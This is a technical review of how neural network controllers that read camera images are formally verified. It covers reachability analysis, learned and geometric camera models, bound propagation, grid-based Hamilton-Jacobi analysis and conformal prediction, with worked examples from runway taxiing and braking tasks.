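# Reachability analysis of vision-based controllers with learned camera models and conformal guarantees

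## Why a controller that reads camera images is hard to prove safe

An end-to-end vision-based controller is a neural network that takes a raw camera image as input and outputs an action, such as a steering angle, a braking force or a motor command. Such controllers have uses in cars and industrial robots, and a related, much-studied system steers an aircraft along a runway using a camera on its wing. Formally verifying a controller means proving, by computation, that the system it controls cannot enter a dangerous state from any starting point in a stated range. The main tool is reachability analysis, which computes all the states a system can reach. Control engineers adopted it from the verification of programs and digital hardware, where it is used to check whether any sequence of inputs can lead to a forbidden state.

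Proofs of this kind work well for controllers whose input is a handful of numbers, such as a position and a heading. Katz, Corso and colleagues reported in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) that the same techniques do not scale to images, and *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) reached the same conclusion. This is partly because of the computation required and partly because of a more basic problem, which is that nobody can write down what a camera does.

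### The closed loop and its reachable sets

Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, describe the system as a loop. The state s(t) is a short list of numbers that fixes the physical situation at step t. The camera P turns the state into an image, the controller C turns the image into an action, and the dynamics f turn state and action into the next state:

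s(t+1) = f(s(t), C(P(s(t))))

In their braking task, a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The state is the gap d and the speed v. The controller reads a camera image and outputs a brake command u between 0 and 1. Every tenth of a second, the gap shrinks by 0.1·v and the speed drops by 0.1·(k·u + a), where k is the strength of the brakes and a is a small constant deceleration. With d = 7, v = 6, k = 9, a = 0.4 and u = 0.5, the next state is d = 6.4 and v = 5.51. The stopped vehicle then appears slightly larger in the next image, from which the controller computes a new u.

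Each action the controller takes changes the next image it receives. In "open-loop" verification, a verifier analyzes the network alone and can prove, for example, that a small change to one image never flips the output. This is useful, but it covers only one decision. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a controller can be robust at every step and still lead to a crash, because small errors compound over a long run.

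Writing the camera as P(s) assumes that each state gives one image, but the same gap to the car ahead looks different at noon and at dusk. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, therefore write P(s, e), where e stands for everything else that affects the image, such as the weather, the appearance of the car ahead and other objects on the road. P(s) is enough for the definitions here, but a full treatment has to cover every admissible e at every step.

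The reachable set at step t contains every state the loop can be in at that step, given that it began somewhere in a set of initial states. The reachable tube is the sequence of these sets from step 0 up to the time horizon T. (Some papers take the union of the sets instead, which makes no difference to whether the system ever enters a forbidden region.)

Safety can then be defined in terms of sets of states. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) distinguishes an avoid property, under which no trajectory may enter the unsafe set at any step, from a reach property, under which every trajectory must enter a goal set at some step. The braking task has elements of both. The gap must never fall below zero over 20 steps, and it must be no more than 3.5 at the end, so a car that stops far short of the obstacle also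 fails. A reach property holds if the whole reachable set lies inside the goal set at one step, but this isn't necessary, since different trajectories may arrive at different times.

All of these properties are about states rather than images because, as Geng and colleagues explain, there is no sensible rule for what makes a pixel safe. "The gap stays above zero" has an exact meaning, but interpreting "the image shows no impending collision" would need a second vision system, which would also have to be verified.

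### Why test runs do not add up to a proof

The usual way to gain confidence in a controller is to simulate it many times. Each simulation covers one initial state and one sequence of disturbances. *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014), a tutorial on reachability, observes that there are uncountably many possibilities. Any finite set of runs therefore leaves almost all of them unexamined. Even if a thousand runs from gaps between 6 and 8 all end in safe stops, there could still be a narrow band of gaps between two test points where the network misreads the image and releases the brake. Neural networks do have failures like this, and Marzari and colleagues conclude that empirical validation alone cannot rule them out.

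Testing is still good at finding failures. One method, called falsification, searches for starting states that lead to a crash. A single confirmed crash disproves the claim of safety, but the controller may still be unsafe if the search finds none.

Reachability analysis advances all possible trajectories together, one step at a time, instead of simulating them one by one. The algorithm takes all the states reachable at step t and applies every admissible input to get all the states reachable at step t+1. The tutorial describes this as a breadth-first version of exhaustive simulation. It takes far more computation than a single run, and it only distinguishes admissible disturbances from inadmissible ones, without assigning them probabilities.

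Computing the exact reachable set is generally impossible for nonlinear systems, as Goubault and Putot (2019) note in *Inner and Outer Reachability for the Verification of Control Systems*. Algorithms instead compute an over-approximation, a set that certainly contains the true one but may be larger. A method with this containment property is called sound. If the over-approximation does not overlap the unsafe region, neither does the true set, so the proof holds. If it does overlap, the system may be unsafe, or the over-approximation may just be too large. The method in the aircraft study by Katz and colleagues therefore had only two outcomes for each starting region, "guaranteed safe" and "inconclusive".

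Most later work has three. The verifier divides the initial states into small boxes, or cells, and computes a tube for each. For the braking task, Geng and colleagues reduce the property to one number, the smaller of two margins: the lowest gap during the run, and 3.5 minus the final gap. A positive number means that the property holds. The tube gives a lower and an upper bound on that number over the whole cell, and the verdict follows from the signs:

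| Bounds on the margin (illustrative) | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 0.2 to 1.1 | satisfying: every state in the cell meets the property |
| −1.5 to −0.3 | violating: every state in the cell breaks it |
| −0.3 to 0.8 | unresolved |

An unresolved cell may contain both good and bad starting states, in which case even the tightest tube could not certify the whole cell. Or all its states may behave alike, and the tube may be too loose. Splitting the cell into smaller ones helps in either case but requires more computation.

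Papers differ slightly in what they call a "violating" cell. Akinwande and colleagues mark a cell as falsified as soon as one sampled trajectory from it is unsafe, even though other states in the cell may be fine. This choice is cautious because it can only shrink the certified region, but it means that percentages of violating cells may not be comparable between papers.

### No equation for the camera

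To apply any of this to the loop above, a verifier needs f, C and P in a form it can compute with. The dynamics f are textbook mechanics, and the controller C is a neural network whose weights are all available. The camera P is the obstacle, because no known formula takes a state such as "gap 7, speed 6" and returns the set of images that a real camera could produce there.

It is hard to state a safety property directly over images. Cai and colleagues give the example of "every image with a car five metres ahead", where no one can say mathematically which arrays of pixels belong to the specification. Katz and colleagues had the same problem with the runway. The aircraft's state has two numbers, its sideways offset from the centre line and its heading error, and a range for each is easy to write down. The controller's input is an 8-by-16 greyscale image, which has 128 numbers, and writing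 a range for those would mean defining everything that looks like a runway.

The size of the input is a separate difficulty. Splitting the range of each of two state variables in half gives 4 cells, while doing the same for 128 pixels gives 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38. An image of 128 pixels is tiny, but Geng and colleagues work with 96-by-96 frames, which have 9,216 pixels.

Researchers had found partial ways around the missing equation. Some took a real image and allowed every pixel to vary by a small amount. This gives a well-defined set of images, but Katz and colleagues object that it covers only noise and leaves out the changes that happen on an actual runway, such as lighting and skid marks. Others modeled the camera geometrically, projecting known shapes onto the image plane. This can be exact for scenes made of a few simple shapes, but it does not extend to complicated ones.

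Later work builds on the approach of Katz and colleagues, who trained a network to stand in for the camera by mapping a state to a plausible image. They connected its output to the controller's input, so the combined network takes a few well-defined numbers and outputs an action, with the pixels as an internal layer. If g is the learned camera, the loop becomes s(t+1) = f(s(t), C(g(s(t)))), where the controller C and the dynamics f are unchanged. This loop is called the surrogate system. A computer can analyse all the images that g can produce for a car five metres ahead, whereas the original question about all images of such a car was unanswerable.

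Several of these papers call g a world model, a term that can mislead. Akinwande and colleagues trace it to systems that learn to play games from pixels, and later to driving. Such a model typically predicts what comes next from past observations and actions, so it has to learn how the world moves as well as how it looks. In a verification loop, the world model only generates the image for a given state, and the known equations f determine how the state changes over time.

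When a learned model replaces the real camera, a safety proof covers only the model, as Cai and colleagues state. Extending the proof to the real camera requires separate evidence from real runs. The usual tool for this is conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns measured errors into a bound that holds with a chosen probability.

### How a set passes through a network

With g in place, the whole step from state to action is one large neural network, and the task is to compute the actions it can produce from a set of states. The network alternates between affine layers and nonlinear functions. The affine layers, which are fully connected or convolutional, take weighted sums of their inputs using fixed weights and add constants. The nonlinear function is usually the ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.

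The method that takes the least computation to propagate a set through a network is interval bounds, which store a lowest and a highest value for each number in the network and update the pair at each operation. These bounds can be too wide because they don't track how the numbers depend on each other. For example, in a network with a single ReLU, let the input x lie between −1 and 2, let y = ReLU(x), and let the output be z = x − y. When x is negative, z equals x, and when x is positive, z is 0, so the true range of z is −1 to 0. Interval bounds put y between 0 and 2, and therefore z between −1 − 2 = −3 and 2 − 0 = 2. The lower bound would require x = −1 and y = 2 at the same time, which is impossible because y is 0 when x is −1.

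Linear relaxation keeps track of how y depends on x by enclosing y between two straight lines in x. The upper line joins the endpoints of the ReLU graph, (−1, 0) and (2, 2), so y ≤ (2/3)(x + 1). More than one lower line is valid, and y ≥ x is one of them. Substituting both bounds into z = x − y gives z ≤ 0 and z ≥ x/3 − 2/3, which is at least −1. The result, −1 to 0, is the exact range of z. Using y ≥ 0 as the lower line, which is also valid, would give −1 to 2. The slope of the lower line is a free parameter, and Akinwande and colleagues, among others, use an optimiser to tune such slopes and tighten the final bound.

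A star set makes the choice unnecessary in this example. It stores a set as a centre plus a weighted sum of directions, x = c + Vα, where the coefficients α satisfy linear constraints. Here the input is x = 0.5 + 1.5·α₁ with α₁ between −1 and 1. An affine layer with weight matrix W and offset b moves the centre to Wc + b and the directions to WV. The constraints don't change, so this step is exact. At the ReLU, the method adds a new coefficient α₂ for y and three constraints: α₂ ≥ 0, α₂ ≥ 0.5 + 1.5·α₁, and α₂ ≤ 1 + α₁. These define the smallest triangle that contains the ReLU's graph over the input range. Minimising and maximising z = 0.5 + 1.5·α₁ − α₂ over the triangle takes two small linear programs, which again give a range of −1 to 0.

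Linear relaxation and star sets are both exact on affine layers and compute a sound enclosure of the output at each ReLU. The enclosure is also exact when a ReLU's input stays on one side of zero, because the ReLU is linear there. It over-approximates the output when the input range straddles zero, and a wider set of states makes this happen at more ReLUs.

Camera images add to the overestimate of the controller's possible actions in two ways. First, a network that generates and then processes 9,216 pixels has many ReLUs, each of which can loosen the bounds. Second, the pixels vary together. If only the gap varies, the true images form a curve in 9,216-dimensional space, with one image for each gap. Interval bounds on the pixels describe a box around that curve, and in nearly every image in the box, parts of the scene don't fit together. For instance, the left edge of the obstacle may match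 one gap and the right edge another. The controller's responses to these images widen the computed range of actions.

Geng and colleagues estimated how much of the excess width comes from the vision part by comparing the full tube with one that used a nearly exact range of actions, found by dense sampling. In that second tube, only the bounds on the dynamics were loose. The camera model and controller accounted for an average of 67 to 78 per cent of the excess across the starting boxes, depending on the task. Their share was 36 to 62 per cent for boxes spanning 1 per cent of the initial range in each direction, and 83 to 96 per cent for boxes spanning 10 per cent. The comparison tube is not a proof because it relies on samples, but the share grows with box size, as expected from the straddling argument.

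### A loop worked by hand

Slack within one step would be tolerable if it stayed there. But each step starts from the set that the previous one produced. The simplest loop that shows the effect has one variable. Let s be a vehicle's offset from the centre of its lane, and suppose that the camera and controller together report it perfectly, as y(t) = s(t). The steering removes a fifth of the reported offset at each step:

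s(t+1) = s(t) − 0.2·y(t)

Since y equals s, this becomes s(t+1) = 0.8·s(t). An initial interval of ±0.01 shrinks to 0.8 times its width at each step and is about ±0.0001 after 20 steps.

We can repeat the calculation with intervals that treat s and y as unrelated, each lying within ±0.01. The largest possible s(t+1) comes from the largest s and the smallest y, which gives 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.012. The half-width has grown by a factor of 1.2, even though the system shrinks s. The next step starts from ±0.012, and the interval grows again for the same reason.

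| Step | True half-width | Interval half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 0.0033 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.0011 | 0.062 |
| 20 | 0.0001 | 0.38 |

By step 20 the computed set is more than 3,000 times too wide. It is still sound, because it contains the true interval, but it is almost useless. If the lane allowed an offset of 0.05, the verdict would become "unresolved" at step 9, even though the vehicle never leaves its initial ±0.01. All of the excess width comes from ignoring that y depends on s. This loop has no ReLU, image error or random input to the camera model, each of which would add more width.

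The direct solution is to keep track of how s and y are related. A star set does this by writing both as 0.01·α with the same α, so the subtraction gives the correct result, 0.008·α. Cai and colleagues apply the same idea to real systems by bounding the dynamics, camera model and controller as one function instead of computing a range of actions first.

Splitting one cell into eight would also help, by reducing the final interval bound to about ±0.048, just inside the lane. But splitting each variable's range into eight pieces produces 4,096 cells for a state with four variables, and Marzari and colleagues note that the number of verifier calls grows exponentially in the worst case.

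Cai and colleagues found both kinds of loss in the earlier analysis of the taxiing aircraft. Within each control period, the analysis computed a range of steering angles and combined it with the range of states as if the two were independent, which introduced what they call one-step error. Between periods, it rounded the reachable set outward to whole cells of a fixed grid, which added multi-step error. In their illustration, the method counts nine cells as reachable after two steps, although the exact set would fit into fewer than three.

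*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) reports that raising the control rate above the aircraft study's one action per second shrinks the region that a verifier can certify, even though engineers normally expect a controller that acts more often to perform better. The paper attributes this to rounding at every step, since a higher rate fits more steps into the same stretch of time and each adds its own error.

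## 2021 to 2025: the first mathematical stand-ins for a camera

### The taxiing aircraft

The learned camera model of Katz and colleagues came with a test case that several later papers reuse. A Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxis at 5 metres per second along a runway at Grant County International Airport, in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. Software crops each picture from the camera on the right wing and shrinks it to the 8-by-16 greyscale input in a way that brightens the runway markings. A neural network from earlier work then estimates the two state variables, the crosstrack position p (the offset from the centre line, in metres) and the heading error θ (in degrees). A fixed formula turns the estimates into a steering angle φ:

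φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

The aircraft moves according to two equations, where v is its speed, Δt the time step and L the 5 metres between its front and back wheels:

p ← p + v·Δt·sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L)·Δt·tan φ

Suppose the aircraft is 2 metres off centre and points 3 degrees outwards. With correct estimates, φ is −2.8 degrees. If we treat one second as a single step, the heading error falls to about 0.2 degrees, but the offset grows to 2.26 metres because the aircraft is still pointing outwards as it turns. It starts to move back towards the centre only in the third second. An aircraft that starts close to the edge and points outwards may cross the edge before then.

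Katz and colleagues wanted to prove that the aircraft never leaves the runway, whose edges lie 10 metres either side of the centre line, and that it ends up near the centre.

### Training the generator

The camera model is a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN), which consists of two networks. The generator takes a state and random numbers, called latents, and outputs an image. The discriminator takes an image and a state and outputs the probability that the image is real. During training, the discriminator learns to separate real images from generated ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator rates as real. The real images were 10,000 simulator pictures at random states, with offsets up to 11 metres and heading errors up to 30 degrees. All came from one 200-metre stretch that begins about 300 metres down the runway.

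There are two latents, each between −1 and 1, which are meant to account for variation in the image that p and θ don't determine. The centre line is dashed, so the view also depends on how far along the runway the aircraft is, which the state doesn't include. The latents also make the computed sets wider because, according to *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), they let the generator produce images that the real camera never would.

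The first generator was a convolutional network, and most verification tools at the time could handle only fully connected networks with ReLUs or similar functions. Katz and colleagues therefore trained a smaller replacement with four hidden layers of 256 units. When they trained it directly against the discriminator, it produced only views that fall between two dashes. This is a common failure called mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of image that the discriminator accepts. Training the small network to copy the large one's output, with a small bonus for images that the discriminator rated highly, worked much better, and they used this copy for the proof.

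Connecting the copy to the steering network gives a single network with four inputs (p, θ and the two latents). Its two outputs are the estimates that determine the steering angle.

### From cells to a guarantee

The verifier splits the ranges of p and θ into 128 parts each, giving 16,384 cells of about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For each cell, it computes the smallest and largest steering angle that the joined network can produce for any state in the cell and any latent values. It bounds the output, splits the input region and bounds again until each result is within 0.0001 of the true optimum. Early runs revealed artefacts in images generated from latents near the ends of their range, so Katz and colleagues narrowed the latent range to ±0.8.

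The motion equations then give a rectangle that contains every state the aircraft can move to from the cell, and each cell that overlaps the rectangle counts as a possible successor. This rounding to whole cells is a source of the excess width that Cai and colleagues later criticised, but it reduces an infinite problem to a finite graph. To check the first property, an algorithm marks every cell beyond the runway edge, then every cell with a marked successor, and so on until nothing changes. An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell will stay on the runway however long it taxis, which reachable tubes with a fixed time horizon can't establish by themselves.

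For the second property, the algorithm works forwards from the set of all cells on the runway whose heading error is below 10 degrees. It repeatedly replaces the set with its successors. If the set stops changing, the aircraft has entered a region that it will not leave.

Both analyses succeeded over most of the range. From any position on the runway with a reasonably small heading error, the aircraft stays on it. The inconclusive cells within the runway lie near the edges, at headings that point outwards, where the aircraft probably has no time to turn. The forward set shrank to a small region around the centre line after 16 seconds. (ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues reprint a figure from the 2022 journal version with a convergence time of 20 seconds, and they also got 20 seconds in their own replication.)

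That replication put numbers on how much the result depends on steering only once per second:

| Steering actions per second | Share of cells verified safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues then analysed a controller that steers continuously. They replaced the joined network within each cell by a linear formula plus an error margin, and obtained a verified share of 84 per cent. This is not yet a proof, because the margins need a separate check, and for around 80 per cent of cells the best available tools ran out of time or crashed. Most of the margins that the tools could check were correct, but a few were too small by about 5 per cent. Widening every margin by 10 per cent reduced the verified share to 83 per cent.

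### What the generator leaves out

Let R(s) be the set of images that the real camera could produce at state s, and G(s) the set that the generator can produce there. If R(s) lies inside G(s) at every state the aircraft visits, the verifier has considered every real steering action, and the guarantee extends to the real camera. Images in G(s) that no camera would produce don't make the proof unsound. But if G(s) lacks an image that the camera produces, the controller's response to that image may fall outside the computed range. This could move the aircraft to a state outside the reachable set, after which the proof no longer bounds its states.

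Coverage is therefore what matters, and Katz and colleagues proposed measuring it by recall, the fraction of training images whose nearest generated image lies within a chosen distance. To find the nearest image, they hold the state fixed and search over the latents. The distance is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences. A distance of 1 corresponds to one pixel changing from white to black, or to all 128 pixels changing by about 0.09. Because a verification tool does the search, the result is the true minimum to within a tolerance, whereas an ordinary search might stop at a worse match.

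The metric ranked the two small generators correctly. The copy generally had smaller distances, and its worst match was an image, at a state near the limit of the range, in which the runway edge line was at a slightly wrong angle. The worst match for the generator with mode collapse was missing large parts of a centre-line dash.

It is harder to say what a good recall score implies about safety. With 128 continuous pixel values, a generator will almost never reproduce a real image exactly. Recall at distance zero is therefore close to zero, and any useful score allows for some mismatch. But a generated image may be close to the real one and still lead to a different action. Katz and colleagues cite earlier work in which sequences of small pixel disturbances could make a neural network steer the aircraft off the runway. One remedy, which they left for later, is to add noise to the generated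 images during the proof. If the proof held for every image within distance r of a generated one, recall at distance r would be the share of sampled images the proof covers.

Even then, recall compares the generator only with its own training images, so a generator could have perfect recall and still miss every condition absent from the data set. The training images came from one stretch of one runway, and Katz and colleagues list other weather and times of day as future work.

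### Writing the camera down from geometry

In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) avoided the coverage problem by building a camera model from optics instead of learning one. They objected that researchers had tested learned abstractions only on samples. Their model is for a landing aircraft, whose camera image shows the left and right edges of a runway as two straight lines. The camera is an ideal pinhole that produces black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels.

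Santa Cruz and Shoukry wanted their camera model to be a ReLU network, so that existing verification tools could analyse it together with the controller. In a perspective image, a point's position depends on its sideways offset divided by its distance, and a ReLU network can't compute this division exactly because it is made of linear pieces. They therefore described the aircraft's state using the image positions of the two ends of a runway edge, plus one extra number computed from those positions, instead of metres and angles. This moved the division out of the network and into the equations of motion.

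The last step is to decide which pixels a line passes through. A pixel turns on if the line crosses any of its four sides, and two segments cross if each one's endpoints lie on opposite sides of the other. Testing this requires checking whether two numbers a and b have the same sign. The quantity |a+b| − |a| − |b| is zero if they do and negative if they don't. For example, 2 and 3 give 0, while 2 and −3 give −4. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a network with hand-set weights can do the whole test. It needs 68 ReLUs per pixel for each line, or 17,408 per line for a 16-by-16 image. The network uses no training data, and its output matches the pinhole formula at every state.

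To verify the landing controller, they divided the new coordinates into 4,096 cubes. They first calculated how much the controller's output could vary within a cube without the aircraft reaching an unsafe configuration in 20 steps, then used a network verifier to check that the output stayed within this limit. The check took an average of 76 seconds per cube, so checking all of them on one machine would take about three and a half days. The controller passed, but the aircraft only had to avoid one specified combination of position, altitude and pitch, which is a much weaker result than proving that it lands.

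The model is exact only for a world that contains two lines. It omits surface texture, lighting and sensor noise, and Santa Cruz and Shoukry list the missing noise as a limitation. Image size is another limitation, because a 96-by-96 image, the size in the braking task, would need more than 600,000 ReLUs per line, not counting the controller.

A second geometric method starts from a complete three-dimensional scene. In 2023, Habeeb, Deka and colleagues introduced "image-invariant regions", within which the camera captures exactly the same image, in *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*. Such regions can exist because an image has finitely many pixels, so a small enough movement may change none of them. The controller outputs the same action throughout a region, so the verifier needs to run the network only once there. Their procedure checks that every trajectory from a starting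 region reaches the target without a collision, and they tested it on a model of a road-following drone in several synthetic scenes.

The drawback is that the regions shrink as the image gains pixels or the scene gains detail, because a smaller movement then changes the image. *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, a follow-up by Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, relaxes the requirement that the images be identical. It uses a rendering algorithm to compute an "interval image", a data structure that represents a set of images from a whole region, and refines the analysis where needed. Both methods apply to synthetic scenes whose geometry is fully known.

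### Moving objects separately

The runway model handles only camera movement, but in many scenes different objects move in different ways. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) divides the image into objects and gives each its own motion. Its hardest example is Acrobot, a simulated chain of two hinged arms. The first arm's image rotates with the first joint, while the second arm's image rotates with the second joint and also shifts, because that arm hangs from the end of the first.

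Each object has a mask α, which gives the extent to which it covers each pixel. With one object, the final pixel is

Y = (1 − α)·background + α·object

If the background is white (1), the arm is black (0), and the arm's possible angles put α between 0.2 and 0.6, then the pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.8. The actual method is more precise because it bounds each pixel with linear functions of the joint angles, which keep some information about how pixels change together. The interval bounds described earlier discard this information. The verifier then passes the bounds through the controller to get a range of actions and combines that range with the range of states.

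Estornell and colleagues tested controllers on three standard simulated tasks (Acrobot, balancing a pole on a cart, and controlling a pendulum) with colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. At that size, bounding the image took 4 seconds for the pendulum, 17 for the cart and 26 for Acrobot. The resulting reachable sets were useful for several steps and then loosened, most of all for the angle of Acrobot's second arm. Some of this looseness comes from treating states and actions as unrelated at each step, and Estornell and colleagues suggest analysing several steps at once to tighten the bounds. The sets also seemed looser for larger images, but the cause is unclear because each image size had its own controller, and the one trained on large images may behave less predictably.

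These reachable sets are sound for the rendered scene, and Estornell and colleagues point out that methods based on learned image generators may lack this guarantee. But someone has to divide the scene into objects and write down how each one moves, which is easy for two arms on a plain background. They also acknowledge that real-world use would need further guarantees about the difference between simulation and reality.

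### Bounding the error of the perception network

All the methods so far produce images or sets of images. Verification can skip the images if perception and control are separate. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* describes a common design in which a perception network estimates the state from the image and a conventional controller acts on the estimate. The controller never reads the pixels, so verification requires only a bound on the estimate's error.

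Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues built on this in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (preprint 2021, final version 2022). They replace both the camera and the perception network with a single "abstraction" that maps each true state to a set of possible estimates. To find the centre of the set, they run the real perception network on many simulated images and fit a linear formula, with different coefficients in different parts of the range, that predicts the network's average output from the true value. They then choose the largest set around that centre for which the vehicle stays safe.

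The lane-keeping loop from the previous section illustrates the calculation. The next offset is s − 0.2·y, where y is the reported offset, and the vehicle must stay within 0.05 of the centre. At s = 0, any report between −0.25 and 0.25 is safe. At s = 0.04, safe reports run from −0.05 to 0.45, so a report can be wrong by up to 0.09 in either direction. At the edge of the lane, this allowance is only 0.05. If every report stays within the allowance for its state, the vehicle stays in the lane at the next step, and therefore at every later step.

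Hsieh and colleagues reverse the usual order of the argument by constructing the abstraction to be safe, which they confirm by running a program checker on the controller code. They then measured in simulation how often the real perception network's outputs fall within the abstraction's sets, without trying to prove that they always do. They tested a lane-keeping car whose perception network reads 512-by-256 colour images, far larger than any in the geometric work, and a robot that drives between rows of corn. In some conditions, more than 90 per cent of the network's outputs fell within the sets. In other parts of the range the match was poor, which they attribute to the strictness of their step-by-step safety requirement.

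A designer can use the sets as a specification for the perception network, and the places where the network fails to meet it show where to collect more data. But the 90 per cent agreement was measured on sampled images, and a violation in the remaining 10 per cent could occur at the worst moment. The method also needs an estimate to bound. The taxiing network provides one because it outputs p and θ before the steering formula is applied, but a controller that goes straight from pixels to a brake command does not.

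### Querying a simulator on a grid

In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022), Chakraborty and Bansal generated camera images with a photorealistic simulator instead of a mathematical model of the camera. They argued that failures found through an abstraction are only as accurate as the abstraction, and that photorealistic simulators are already available.

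Their method computes a backward reachable tube, which is the set of starting states from which the system eventually becomes unsafe. In the taxiing task, l(x) is the distance from state x to the unsafe region, positive on the runway and negative off it. V(x) is the lowest value of l that the aircraft reaches when it starts from x. If V(x) is negative, the aircraft leaves the runway at some point, so the tube consists of the states where V is zero or below.

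Finding V by simulation would take one run per starting state. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a technique from optimal control, instead treats V as the solution of a differential equation. The equation relates V at each state to V at the states the aircraft moves to next, so a solver can compute all the values together, backwards in time. The solver needs the steering action at each point of a grid, but no other information about the camera. Chakraborty and Bansal rendered a 360-by-200 colour image at each of 101 × 101 × 101 grid points, with position along the runway as the third variable, and recorded the controller's action at each point. The whole analysis took about 6.5 hours, whereas they estimated that simulating a trajectory from every grid point would have taken 67.5 days.

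The tube revealed failures that would be hard to guess. It was larger when the aircraft started on the right of the centre line, because the camera on the right wing has a narrower view of the runway from there. It was also unusually large about 110 metres along the runway. Replaying a trajectory from that region showed that the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centre line, so the aircraft followed it off the edge. The aircraft stayed on the runway when the marking was painted over in the images, and also at night, when the marking was too dark to see. A random search took an average of 145 simulations to find this failure once.

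A learned camera model can miss features such as the marking. Katz and colleagues took their training images from a stretch that starts about 300 metres down the runway. If the two papers measure from the same point, those images never included the marking at close range, and the recall metric would not have shown that it was missing.

The grid can't guarantee anything about the states between its points, which are 22 centimetres apart across the runway and 1.5 metres apart along it. The recorded action is correct at each point, but between points the solver assumes that the action changes smoothly. Justifying that assumption would require a limit on how fast the action can change. For example, if the steering angle could change by at most K degrees per metre across the runway, then its value anywhere between two neighbouring points in that direction would be within 0.11·K degrees of its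 value at the nearer point. But nobody has such a limit for a renderer combined with a large vision network, and the runway marking shows how abruptly this network's estimates can go wrong. A narrow band of failures could lie between two points without affecting either. The earlier study's 16,384 cells don't leave such gaps, because the verifier bounds the action over the whole of each cell.

Chakraborty and Bansal therefore call their tube approximate. It is better understood as a very efficient search for failures, each of which a simulation can confirm, than as a proof that the states outside it are safe.

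The grid also grows quickly with the number of variables. For a wheeled robot with five state variables in an office building, they needed about 24 million points, and rendering the images and running the network took six days. They found that the robot drove into a particular wall, and that changing the wall's colour led it to choose a sensible path. To add variables for lighting and cloud, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) replaced the grid with a neural network trained to satisfy the same differential equation. The network covered morning, evening and night under clear and overcast skies, and took about 15 hours for a runway, compared with an estimated 19 hours for a grid. But this makes the tube itself a learned approximation, with errors of unknown size between samples. The paper's conformal guarantee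 applies to a separate detector that warns of failures while the aircraft is moving, not to the accuracy of the tube.

### The choice between exactness and coverage

By 2025, a verifier could use an exact geometric model of a simple scene or an unproven learned model of a complicated one. Every weight or mask in a geometric model has a physical meaning, so anyone can inspect the model. Geometric models work for runway edges, jointed arms and synthetic roads because somebody can list everything in the picture, which is impossible for skid marks, worn paint or the back of an arbitrary car. A learned generator can reproduce the appearance of anything that occurs often enough in its training images, but nobody can inspect its weights in the same way to establish what it has left out.

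A geometric model is also inexact, since even an exact pinhole camera differs from the camera on the wing. But its assumptions are written down, so an engineer knows what to check. A learned model has to be checked by comparing its behaviour with the real system's. Katz and colleagues made a start by simulating taxi runs from nine positions, once with true images and once with generated ones. The two sets of paths looked alike, and all of them ended near the centre line. But the paper gave no bound on how far a run with real images could depart from the modelled one.

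## 2023 to 2025: using conformal prediction to carry a proof over to the real system

Conformal prediction can supply the missing bound. Researchers run the real system several dozen times, measure how far each run departs from the verified model, and derive a limit on a new run's departure that holds with, say, 95 per cent probability. If the verified tube stays farther than that limit from every unsafe state, the new run is safe with at least that probability.

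Between 2023 and 2025, researchers tried measuring the departure at several points in the loop: the states the vehicle passes through, the controller's actions, and a perception network's estimate of the state.

### Ranking the errors of past runs

The number measured on each run is its nonconformity score. Given scores from k runs, the method assumes that those runs and the next one are exchangeable, which means that reordering all k+1 runs would not change their joint probability distribution. Independent runs are exchangeable if their starting states come from the same distribution and nothing else about the system changes.

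The new run's score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to k+1 among all the scores (ignoring ties for the moment). Sort the k known scores from smallest to largest, and call the r-th one δ(r). The new score is at most δ(r) exactly when fewer than r known scores lie below it, which means that its own rank is r or lower. That covers r of the k+1 equally likely ranks, so

P(new score ≤ δ(r)) = r/(k+1)

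For this to be at least 1 − α, r must be at least (k+1)(1 − α). The smallest whole number that qualifies is

r = ⌈(k+1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Ties can only raise the probability. The argument makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, and it holds for any number of runs.

With 99 runs and α = 0.05, r is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the bound is the 95th smallest score. With 19 runs, r is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the bound is the largest score. With 18 runs, 19 × 0.95 = 18.05 rounds up to 19, but there is no 19th score, so the only valid bound is infinity. A finite bound needs at least 1/α − 1 runs, which is 19 for 95 per cent and 99 for 99 per cent. Extra runs don't raise the stated probability, but with enough of them the bound no longer depends on the single worst run.

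The scores must come from runs that were not used to train the model. A network usually makes smaller errors on its training data than on new data, so scores from training runs would not be exchangeable with the score from a new run. Researchers therefore split their data into a training set and a calibration set, which is why this version is called split conformal prediction.

Each score also has to summarise a whole run, because each state depends on the one before and successive camera frames are therefore not exchangeable. If the score is the largest error at any step of a run, a single bound covers every step.

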